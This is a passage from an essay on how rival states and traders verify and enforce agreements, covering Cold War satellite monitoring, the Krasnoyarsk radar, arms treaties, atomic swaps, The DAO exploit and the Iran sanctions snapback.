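In the late 1950s American officials knew so little about Soviet missile production that they feared falling dangerously behind. U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union, but in May 1960 Soviet air defences shot one down and the flights over Soviet territory stopped. CORONA, a secret satellite programme of the CIA and the Air Force, took over the photography.

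CORONA satellites photographed their targets with a large film camera, then released the film in a capsule that came down by parachute and was caught in mid-air by an aircraft over the Pacific. By the CIA's count, the first 13 missions failed. Engineers suspected that the hot-gas rockets meant to spin the capsule steadily were making it cartwheel, so they switched to cold gas, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*. On 18 August 1960, the Air Force launched Discoverer XIV into polar orbit, and its capsule brought back CORONA's first film. The NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, lists the capsule as the first object ejected from an orbiting satellite and recovered in mid-air.

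The satellite pictures arrived while American agencies were arguing over how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an internal memorandum, records how much their estimates had differed the year before. In June 1961 they settled on a joint estimate, but a memorandum in the State Department's historical records shows that by September analysts thought it was probably too high. Later that month the agencies replaced it with a much lower one, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

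| Who estimated, and when | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |

CORONA was only partly responsible for the change. Analysts also had new evidence from the Soviet test range and had begun reviewing their figures by May. They believed they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be, so the upper figure of 25 allowed for sites they might have missed. The Air Force looked at the same evidence and still thought there were twice as many.

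Even so, the satellites let Washington check the great missile strength claimed in Soviet propaganda without asking Moscow. Such a check is very valuable in Fearon's model. It is harder to say whether it made war less likely. The same September estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of which could reach only Europe. Historians often explain Khrushchev's decision to put such missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly as an attempt to make up for a weakness the Americans had discovered.

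### Spying by agreement

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972 with two agreements. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited each side to two areas defended against incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the numbers of certain offensive launchers for five years.

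Negotiators had looked hard for ways to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Under both agreements, each party would verify compliance with its own "national technical means", which in practice meant satellites, radars and listening posts. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means, so blinding a satellite would be a breach. Each also promised not to impede them by deliberate concealment, but didn't have to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. This worried the American delegation, so it made a separate statement about covered places for fitting out and berthing submarines.

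The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev, one American and one Soviet, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting satellite monitoring. Neither government gave up much, since the satellites were already flying. But both had now promised not to obstruct the monitoring, so a country that began to cover its silos would be breaking that promise, which would warn the other side even before it knew what was being hidden.

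This way of checking also determined what the agreements could limit. Missile silos are large, concrete-lined holes that take a long time to build and cannot be moved. So the Interim Agreement banned new silos for intercontinental missiles, and the parties agreed not to enlarge existing ones by more than 10 to 15 per cent. The United States could have up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launch tubes, and the Soviet Union 62 with 950. A country replacing older launchers with a new submarine had to start dismantling the old launchers once the submarine began sea trials. Mobile land-based missiles were a harder problem. The United States dropped its demand for an explicit ban and said only that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

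The agreement limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads. It also allowed each side to modernise its missiles, and the American Minuteman III already carried three warheads. A country with 1,000 silos could therefore go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without building any new silos.

Complaints about cheating went to a Standing Consultative Commission, which had members from both sides and no power to impose a penalty. Either party could leave either agreement on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The United States left the ABM Treaty in this way in 2002.

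### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty required each side to place new missile-warning radars at the edge of its country, facing outwards, because a large radar deep inside the country could help direct interceptors at incoming warheads. Such radars take years to build, so the rule also gave each side early notice if the other was preparing a nationwide defence.

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border. It had been under construction for several years, and cloud and the long northern nights had helped to hide it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Despite this delay, the satellite found the radar about four years before American officials expected it to start working, in 1987.

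Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. Twenty American senators later argued that its power and its position near missile bases pointed to missile defence. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which draws on the memoirs of two Soviet experts who had taken part in arms control, gives the most likely explanation. The military wanted to close a gap in its early-warning network, but the site that the treaty allowed, near Norilsk, had severe weather and nothing to support construction, and building inland was cheaper. The subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) also describes the radar as closing the final gap in coverage. Satellite pictures proved a breach by showing where the radar stood and which way it faced, but they could not show why the Soviet Union had built it, so Americans who agreed about the breach could still disagree about the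 danger.

The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation but took no military countermeasure. Some Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit "offsetting violations" of its own. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. Five years after the discovery, the president's advisers were still debating whether to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States a legal basis for suspending parts of the treaty. Colin Powell sent Reagan a staff paper on the dispute with a July 1988 memorandum, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. No agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and some advisers feared that declaring a material breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

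Washington did use one penalty, which was to hold up other agreements. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that in August 1988 Washington declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar came down. This mattered because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce long-range weapons.

Soviet officials had known for some time that they were in the wrong. Katayev (1986), an arms control official, wrote in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. Soviet officials continued to deny the breach in public. In July 1988 Moscow said that it had halted construction the previous October, and offered to dismantle the radar if the Americans would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Washington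 refused to make concessions in return for the correction of a breach. Moscow then tried handing the site to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* complained that the dispute had become a matter of "face".

Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to remove the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that a station the size of the Egyptian pyramids had been an open violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Dismantling seems to have begun only around May 1990, according to the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

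So the remedy came nearly seven years after the discovery. Detection achieved something in that time, because the radar never entered service and the ABM Treaty survived. But the pressure worked on a leader who wanted something only Washington could give. Critics have long complained that the United States is better at detecting violations than at responding to them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Krasnoyarsk partly supports the complaint, although a quicker and harsher response might have ended the treaty the United States was trying to defend.

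### What satellites could not see

A ten-storey radar is about the easiest thing for a satellite to spot, but photographs could not show how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone or how many interceptors a factory had in storage. By the mid-1980s both sides also had small cruise missiles that looked the same from above whether they could carry conventional explosives 300 miles or a nuclear warhead 3,000 miles.

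The worst failure involved biological weapons. In April 1972, weeks before the Moscow summit, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. The convention has no inspectors or verification system. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. During the 1970s the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed many thousands of people.

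In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it from outside, because vats for growing anthrax look much like vats for making vaccine, and satellites cannot see inside the buildings that house them. Defectors eventually revealed much of the weapons programme, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. The breach had lasted almost two decades, even though the Biological Weapons Convention had more members than SALT and imposed a much broader ban.

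The superpowers had discussed the obvious remedy, sending inspectors, since the start of the Cold War, but had almost never agreed on it.

### When monitoring makes a deal unsafe

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so rarely agree to avoid the cost of arming, extending Fearon's question about war. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors see too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how best to attack it.

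In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other monitors it. Let *S* be the value that a deal saves by avoiding conflict, *G* what the first state would gain if its arming succeeded, and *k* the cost of trying. In each period the attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and if it fails the monitor detects it with probability *τ*. With *δ* as the weight on the next period, the state will keep the deal if

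*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The left side is what the second state stands to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. Suppose peace is worth 100 to the two states together. Without a deal, the monitoring state can expect 45 and the second state 35, so a deal saves 20. Secret arming costs the second state 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, which would raise its 35 to 75. With *δ* at 0.99, a 19 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter the second state from arming secretly. If satellites can provide that chance, the deal doesn't need inspectors.

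Suppose they can't, and inspectors come in. What the inspectors learn raises the monitoring state's expected result in a war from 45 to 55 and lowers the other state's from 35 to 30. The deal now saves only 15 and the temptation to arm is larger, so the chance of detection needed for a deal rises to 42 per cent. If the inspectors learn enough to raise the monitoring state's expected result above about 58, no deal will work, even with perfect detection. To keep that state from attacking, the terms would have to favour it so much that the other state would do better to expel the inspectors and arm.

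In the model, however, a workable deal always exists when inspections reveal nothing of military use, no matter how tempting it is to cheat. Structured transparency tries to create this condition. The result is encouraging, but it covers only shifts in power that come from arming or from what the inspectors learn. It would not help the declining state in Fearon's example, which can see its rival growing stronger by legal means.

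Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of cases. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because its war stocks had run dangerously low and the First Lord of the Admiralty didn't want anyone to see "the bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq after 1991, Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces and to the security office that hid his weapons programmes, even after he had suspended the programmes. The same office protected him personally, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials concluded that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

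Coe and Vaynman compare a proposed missile freeze that failed in 1964 with the similar SALT talks that succeeded in 1972, and attribute the difference to better satellites. This is plausible, but the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by 1972, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have locked it into inferiority. An essay in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that American leaders favoured arms control when they thought it would give them an advantage. Eisenhower's proposal that each side allow the other to fly over its territory would have exposed Soviet weakness. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. That may be true, but its rival would still have to agree to the deal.

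The arms races in the cases studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The stakes are therefore high, but it is unclear from this figure how much of that spending a safer method of inspection would have prevented.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators could make inspection safer. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not track them.

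In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either. According to Coe and Vaynman, the second round succeeded because the Americans narrowed the proposal to close monitoring of a single production site, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one. Some violations might still have escaped notice, but both sides judged that the monitoring would catch enough of them.

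The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about the risk. Gorbachev's circle concluded that the generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues more broadly that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban continued. Russia later tested and deployed a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States judged to violate the treaty. Russia denied it, years of complaints changed nothing, and the treaty ended in 2019. Krepon compares this to Krasnoyarsk,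 where the military also wanted something that a treaty forbade and relied on a thin cover story. But this time no Russian leader wanted a new treaty enough to give up the weapon.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited warheads, which SALT I had left uncounted. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. (Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.) The two sides exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved. Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the objects on its front end, which the hosts had draped to hide their design. Each side could then check the other's declarations against satellite images of other sites.

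### Treaties without partners

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, though it said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The next month a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but its inspectors could no longer check how many warheads a missile carried.

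New START expired in February 2026. President Trump rejected Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits while they worked on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, note that the world has no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s.

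The United States wants the next agreement to include China, which Kroenig and Marine expect to have 1,500 warheads by 2035. China has little reason to accept limits now. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Equal limits would require enormous cuts by the United States and Russia or permit an enormous build-up by China. And if each country wants enough weapons to deter the other two combined, no set of numbers will satisfy all three.

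On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that they set out no steps towards limits, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable. In a small sign of movement, Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it joins any arms control.

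Washington and Moscow can see far more of each other's nuclear forces than they could in 1972, but they have fewer agreements about those forces. Better satellite cameras would not have prevented this decline.

### Secure forces and slow detection

The agreements may have held less because of satellites than because each superpower could tolerate some cheating. By 1972 each had enough missiles on submarines and in silos to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Hiding 100 warheads beyond a limit of 1,550 hardly changes the balance, but if both sides have promised to have none, the same 100 could let the cheating state dictate terms. Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that a ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100.

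In the earlier example of Fearon's condition for keeping an agreement, cheating was worth 10 a year and the other side had about two years to detect and answer a breach. If secure retaliatory forces reduce the value of cheating to 1 a year and nothing else changes, the other side has about 22 years. Krasnoyarsk then looks less like a narrow escape, because a single radar was worth very little without a surrounding missile defence, which the Soviet Union would have needed years more to build.

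The ABM Treaty helped preserve this tolerance, which made the treaty easy to keep, by leaving both countries open to retaliation. Krepon describes the treaty's rules on radars as a way for the superpowers to show each other that they accepted their own vulnerability. During the SALT talks, the American delegation also said that later agreements should reduce threats to the survival of both sides' retaliatory forces.

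Retaliatory forces can't be the whole explanation, though. The naval treaties restrained battleship building for more than a decade, at a time when no country could quickly destroy another. Like SALT, they limited weapons that took longer to build than to detect. Secure retaliatory forces also didn't produce agreements by themselves, since both superpowers kept spending heavily on every category of weapon they could not count. The satellites seem to have made it possible to agree on particular limits, while the retaliatory forces made late detection and weak penalties tolerable.

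A technology that gave one side permanent dominance would remove that margin for error. Another essay in War on the Rocks warns that an AI race for a lasting monopoly may lack the parity and mutual vulnerability that some nuclear agreements partly relied on. If cheating in Fearon's example were worth 100 a year instead of 10, the other side would have about ten weeks to detect the breach and respond.

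## Escrow, smart contracts and the failure of The DAO

The United States needed nearly seven years to get the Krasnoyarsk radar removed, partly because the ABM Treaty set no penalty for a breach. With escrow, the parties settle the consequences in advance. They give something valuable to a third party, who releases it only when they have done what they promised.

Strangers have long used escrow to trade without having to trust each other. The buyer of a house doesn't want to pay before owning it, and the seller doesn't want to sign it over before being paid. An escrow agent takes both the money and the deed, checks them, and passes each to its new owner. If one side fails to deliver, the agent returns what the other deposited. But both sides have to trust the agent, who could steal the money or take a bribe. They usually rely on the courts to keep the agent honest, and rival governments have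 no court that could do this for them.

A smart contract replaces the escrow agent with a program on a shared ledger, or blockchain. Many computers keep copies of the ledger, and each runs the program and checks the result. The program holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. Anyone can read the code before depositing anything. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) assumes that nobody, including the contract's creator, can remove a published contract or change its terms. The traders have to trust the code and the people who run the ledger instead of an agent.

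### How an atomic swap works

Suppose Alice wants to trade 100 guilders on one ledger for Bob's 100 florins on another. Whoever pays first may get nothing in return. An atomic swap ensures that either both payments happen or neither does. Someone using the name TierNolan proposed the idea on a Bitcoin forum in 2013, and according to *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025) it remained largely theoretical for four years. Traders now use it routinely.

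The swap relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. The code is easy to compute, but recovering the data from it is practically impossible. Alice chooses a secret number and publishes only its code, which serves as a lock that only the secret can open.

Engel, Herlihy and Xue (2021) set out the steps in *Failure is (literally) an Option*. Assume a day is long enough for one trader to post something on either ledger and for the other to notice it.

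1. Alice puts her guilders into a contract on the guilder ledger. It will pay Bob if he supplies the secret by the end of day 4. Otherwise it will return the guilders to Alice.
2. Bob checks Alice's contract, then puts his florins into a contract on the florin ledger with the same lock. It will pay Alice if she supplies the secret by the end of day 3. Otherwise it will return the florins to Bob.
3. Alice checks Bob's contract and sends it the secret, which gets her the florins. The secret is now on the florin ledger, where Bob can read it.
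4. Bob copies the secret into the guilder contract and collects the guilders.

Bob needs the secret to take Alice's guilders, and at first only Alice knows it. She reveals it when she takes the florins, so she can't take them and keep her guilders. If she never uses the secret, both contracts give refunds.

The order and the deadlines both matter. If Bob deposited first, Alice could take his florins without having put up any guilders. If both contracts expired at the end of day 3, she could collect the florins at the last minute and leave Bob no time to collect the guilders. Even with the extra day, if Bob misses his deadline, Alice gets her guilders back and keeps the florins too.

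Larger groups can trade in the same way. In Herlihy's example, Alice pays Bob in one currency, Bob pays Carol in another, and Carol signs her Cadillac over to Alice. He proves that such a swap can offer three guarantees. If everyone follows the steps, every transfer happens. Anyone who follows them ends up no worse off, whatever the others do, apart from having assets tied up for a while. No group can gain by deviating. These guarantees are possible only if a chain of transfers leads from every trader to every other. Otherwise some traders would be giving assets to people who gave them nothing, even indirectly, and would do better to skip those transfers.

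### Deposits that a cheat loses

In the two-party swap, once Alice has locked up her guilders, Bob can wait to see what the market does. If guilders fall, he can walk away, and Alice can't use her money until the deadline. To discourage this, Engel and colleagues have each trader post a small deposit. If one trader abandons the trade, the contract automatically pays that trader's deposit to the other. Somebody has to post the first deposit without protection, but a trader who would not risk tying up 100 coins may be willing to risk one.

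They suggest that a deposit of 2 per cent is often appropriate. If guilders then fall by 5 per cent, Bob walks away, because he saves 5 per cent and loses only the 2 per cent deposit. Alice gets some compensation, but the trade doesn't happen. A deposit deters cheating only if it is larger than the gain from cheating. If the contract registers a breach with probability *q* and cheating is worth *g*, the deposit has to exceed *g*/*q*.

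Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, has used deposits to protect its own ledger since 2022. The people whose computers approve new entries lock up ether, Ethereum's currency, and lose some of it if they sign two contradictory versions of the ledger. This offence is well suited to an automatic penalty because the two signatures are enough to prove it.

A deposit could have helped the two states in Fearon's commitment problem. Once stronger, A would gain 25 by breaking its promise to B and taking 90 of the prize instead of 65. B could believe the promise if A had locked up 30 and was certain to lose it by breaking its word. The contract would have to destroy the deposit rather than give it to B, because A might use its new strength to take it back. If the contract had only an even chance of detecting the breach, the deposit would have to exceed 50.

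So escrow can in principle solve the problem that provides the best argument for a singleton. However, A and B would need a contract that did what they intended and reliably detected any breach, and A would need to have no other way to get its deposit back.

### The DAO

The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund with no managers or employees that launched on Ethereum in April 2016. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to fund, and a program carried out their decisions. The sale raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, making it one of the largest crowdfunding campaigns to that date.

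In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the program. Members could leave the fund and take their share, but the program paid them before it finished updating its records. The attacker used this gap to withdraw the same share repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether. The program had run exactly as written. The ether went into an offshoot of the fund, whose rules prevented anyone from spending it for several weeks.

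No controlling authority could simply return the money (Fortune, 2016). A group of friendly hackers tried to steal it back and partly succeeded. One of them, Griff Green, worked for the company that had written The DAO's code, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet.

The other option was to change the ledger. Developers prepared a new version of Ethereum's software that would move the ether in The DAO and its offshoots into a recovery contract, from which investors could reclaim one ether for every 100 tokens. This was a "hard fork", meaning that computers running the new version would no longer agree with those running the old one. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork*, on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make the decision. A vote of ether holders would set the default in one of the main programs for running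 Ethereum. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* put the vote in favour at 87 per cent, though this counted only those who chose to vote.

The change took effect on 20 July. In *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), Ethereum's co-founder Buterin reported that it had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 per cent of miners, who at the time added new entries to the ledger, had adopted it. Some people refused and carried on with the original ledger under the name Ethereum Classic. A few days later, in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Buterin explained that everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned both currencies. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence called the blockchain "absolute truth" and promised a ledger free from outside interference.

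The majority could rewrite its own ledger but could not make the minority accept the change. The majority was very unlike a singleton, because the dissenters left with a complete copy of everything they had owned. States in a territorial dispute can't split this way, because territory can't be copied.

The episode also showed that the code's authority depended on people continuing to run it. If two rival governments relied on such a ledger, they would have to worry about who could persuade, bribe or force its operators to change the record. The governments could run the ledger themselves, but then either government might refuse to recognise an entry that hurt its own interests.

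Some newer networks let a small committee intervene. In April 2026 a thief stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service unrelated to the 2016 fund. Some of the stolen ether was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council altered a contract, froze about 30,766 ether and restored the original contract, all in one operation, according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported that the freeze came within days of the theft. Releasing the money required a further decision by Arbitrum's governance. The freeze took much less time than the argument over The DAO, and it didn't split the network. But Arbitrum's users had to trust a committee, much as a house buyer has to trust an escrow agent.

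### What the parties wrote and what they meant

The DAO's investors intended each member to withdraw a share only once, but the code allowed repeated withdrawals. A week after the attack, the Ethereum developer Szilágyi admitted in *DAO Wars* (2016) that smart contracts took much more effort to write than he and his colleagues had expected.

A decade of practice has not solved the problem. According to Anthropic, an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading application, in November 2025 by exploiting the direction in which its code rounded numbers. *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026) described an unprecedented period of security incidents in the industry, while a leading group of security volunteers struggled to raise money.

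AI makes such flaws cheaper to find. Anthropic and the research programme MATS tested AI agents on copies of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reported that the agents took up to $4.6 million in simulation. In 2,849 newer contracts, the agents found two flaws that nobody had known about. GPT-5's simulated takings from these were $3,694, which barely covered the search's cost of about $3,476 in late 2025. More capable models have appeared since. Developers can also use them to check a contract before publishing it, but attackers can keep searching for flaws as long as the contract holds money.

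Even flawless code would not settle what an agreement ought to require. Drexler expects AI to produce provably secure software, but a proof can only show that a program meets its specification. The ABM Treaty's rule on where to put warning radars would be fairly easy to program, but its withdrawal clause would be harder because it depended on a country's "supreme interests". A programmer could leave the clause out, but then both governments might refuse to sign.

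An AI arbitrator could interpret such language. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that parties agree in advance to send disputes to a neutral AI system. The system would first check with them that it had understood their agreement. If a dispute arose, it would collect documents, interview each side, consider the case from different legal and moral viewpoints, and explain its decision. It could then automatically release money from escrow or impose a penalty, with a small extra penalty for evidence that was very probably fake. A party could pay for a more thorough review by the AI, pay more for human auditors, and finally go to court.

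Cheap arbitration would make many agreements worthwhile that are now too small to justify a lawsuit. It would also bring back the trusted third party that smart contracts were supposed to remove. Forethought acknowledges that existing AI systems may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases and that nobody can yet verify their neutrality to the necessary standard. People would also need a lot of evidence that such a system was impartial before they let it decide anything important. Forethought recommends starting with low-stakes disputes, or running an AI arbitrator alongside a human one whose decision counts. It expects diplomats to adopt these tools later than businesses do.

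Binding agreements can also serve bad ends. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help companies collude or a small group plan a coup. In simulated games, AI agents that can bind themselves by contract learn to cooperate across a wide range of situations, which would be as useful to a price-fixing ring as to an honest trader. AI negotiators might also use these tools to put deposits in place as soon as they find a deal.

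### Who tells the contract what happened

In the atomic swap, the secret proves that Alice has collected her florins, but most promises concern events that leave no such proof on a ledger. If a contract is supposed to release payment when a ship reaches port, someone has to report its arrival. Programmers call this reporter an oracle. Anyone who can corrupt the oracle can take the money, so a contract worth $10 million needs an oracle that would cost more than $10 million to corrupt. Using several oracles helps, as does requiring each to post a deposit, provided that no one can bribe most of them cheaply.

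A smart contract may need someone to report even an event on another ledger. Kelp DAO had relied on a single verifier to confirm messages between ledgers. After the theft, it argued with LayerZero, which supplied the messaging system, over who was to blame for that setup. Value The Markets' *KelpDAO and LayerZero Dispute Over $292 Million Exploit* reported Kelp's defence that using a single verifier was common and that LayerZero's own guidelines had encouraged it.

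Arms control would make the oracle's job much harder. A contract could have confiscated the deposit of any country that exceeded New START's warhead limit, but somebody would still have had to count the warheads. If an automatic fine had depended on the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, both governments would have had even more reason to pressure whoever judged it. In the example of A and B, A might threaten B until B reported that A had kept its promise. AI arbitrators do not yet solve this problem. Forethought lists conflicting evidence about the physical world among the things they can't handle, which is one reason it suggests starting with entirely digital disputes.

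### Assets that stay outside the ledger

Herlihy's proof assumes that every transfer of value appears on a blockchain. In his example, Alice, Bob and Carol live in a state that records car ownership on one, so the contract can make Alice the legal owner of the Cadillac. The contract cannot make Carol hand over the car, and if she keeps it locked in her garage, Alice will have to call the police.

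Owners of purely digital assets sometimes need the authorities too. After thieves took $6.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, its lawyers obtained a worldwide freezing order. Lyon (2026) reported in *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin* that they delivered the order by sending tiny payments to the addresses that held stolen bitcoin. The bitcoin ledger recorded the payments but could not enforce the order, so Binance depended on courts and on businesses that have to obey them.

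States have nobody comparable to turn to, and no state can place its army in escrow. A ledger could record a tank division as a neighbouring country's property, but the tanks would stay where they were and their crews would follow the same orders as before. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that AI systems might avoid the usual consequences of mistrust, such as arms races and constant monitoring, if they could bind themselves much better than people can. But a binding promise by a government's AI system would not bind the government if the government's soldiers could ignore the promise.

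A government could still lock up money. It might also put its access to foreign markets at risk through sanctions agreed in advance, or accept physical locks on equipment such as AI chips. Whether any of these would be enough to prevent cheating depends on how much the government would gain from it. A deposit of $100 billion might easily hold a government to a limit on patrol boats, but it would do little to restrain one that expected cheating to make it permanently dominant, because it could then take the deposit back.

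## Automatic sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal

A smart contract can penalise a breach without anyone's permission, but only by moving assets it already holds. The governments that negotiated the 2015 Iran nuclear deal wanted a similar penalty for a whole country, so they wrote a clause, usually called "snapback", under which United Nations sanctions on Iran would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

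Iran made the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In return, the others agreed to lift nuclear-related sanctions, including those in six Security Council resolutions passed between 2006 and 2010.

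### Turning the veto around

To impose sanctions, the 15-member Security Council needs nine votes in favour and no veto from any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). If the deal had cancelled the old sanctions outright, punishing a breach would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Iran would have known this, so the threat of new sanctions would have had little force. But Iran had no reason to accept limits on its nuclear programme if the old sanctions stayed.

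The negotiators got around this with a resolution that replaced the old ones. RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal* describes how it kept a reference to the old resolutions so that they could come back into force. The Council unanimously adopted the new resolution in July 2015 as *Resolution 2231*. Together with the text of the deal, it sets out the following steps.

1. A participant that thinks another is breaking the deal complains to a joint commission, which has 15 days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers can take another 15. Either side can also ask a three-member advisory board for an opinion, which binds nobody, and the commission then has up to five days to consider it.
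2. If the complaining state is still not satisfied, it can notify the Security Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". This starts a 30-day clock.
3. Any Council member can propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote before the 30 days are up.
4. If the Council adopts the resolution, the relief continues. Otherwise the six old resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The complaining state can prevent this by reporting that the issue has been resolved.

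| | Ordinary vote on sanctions | Vote under snapback |
|---|---|---|
| **The Council votes on** | Imposing sanctions | Continuing sanctions relief |
| **If a permanent member vetoes** | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| **If fewer than nine members vote in favour** | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

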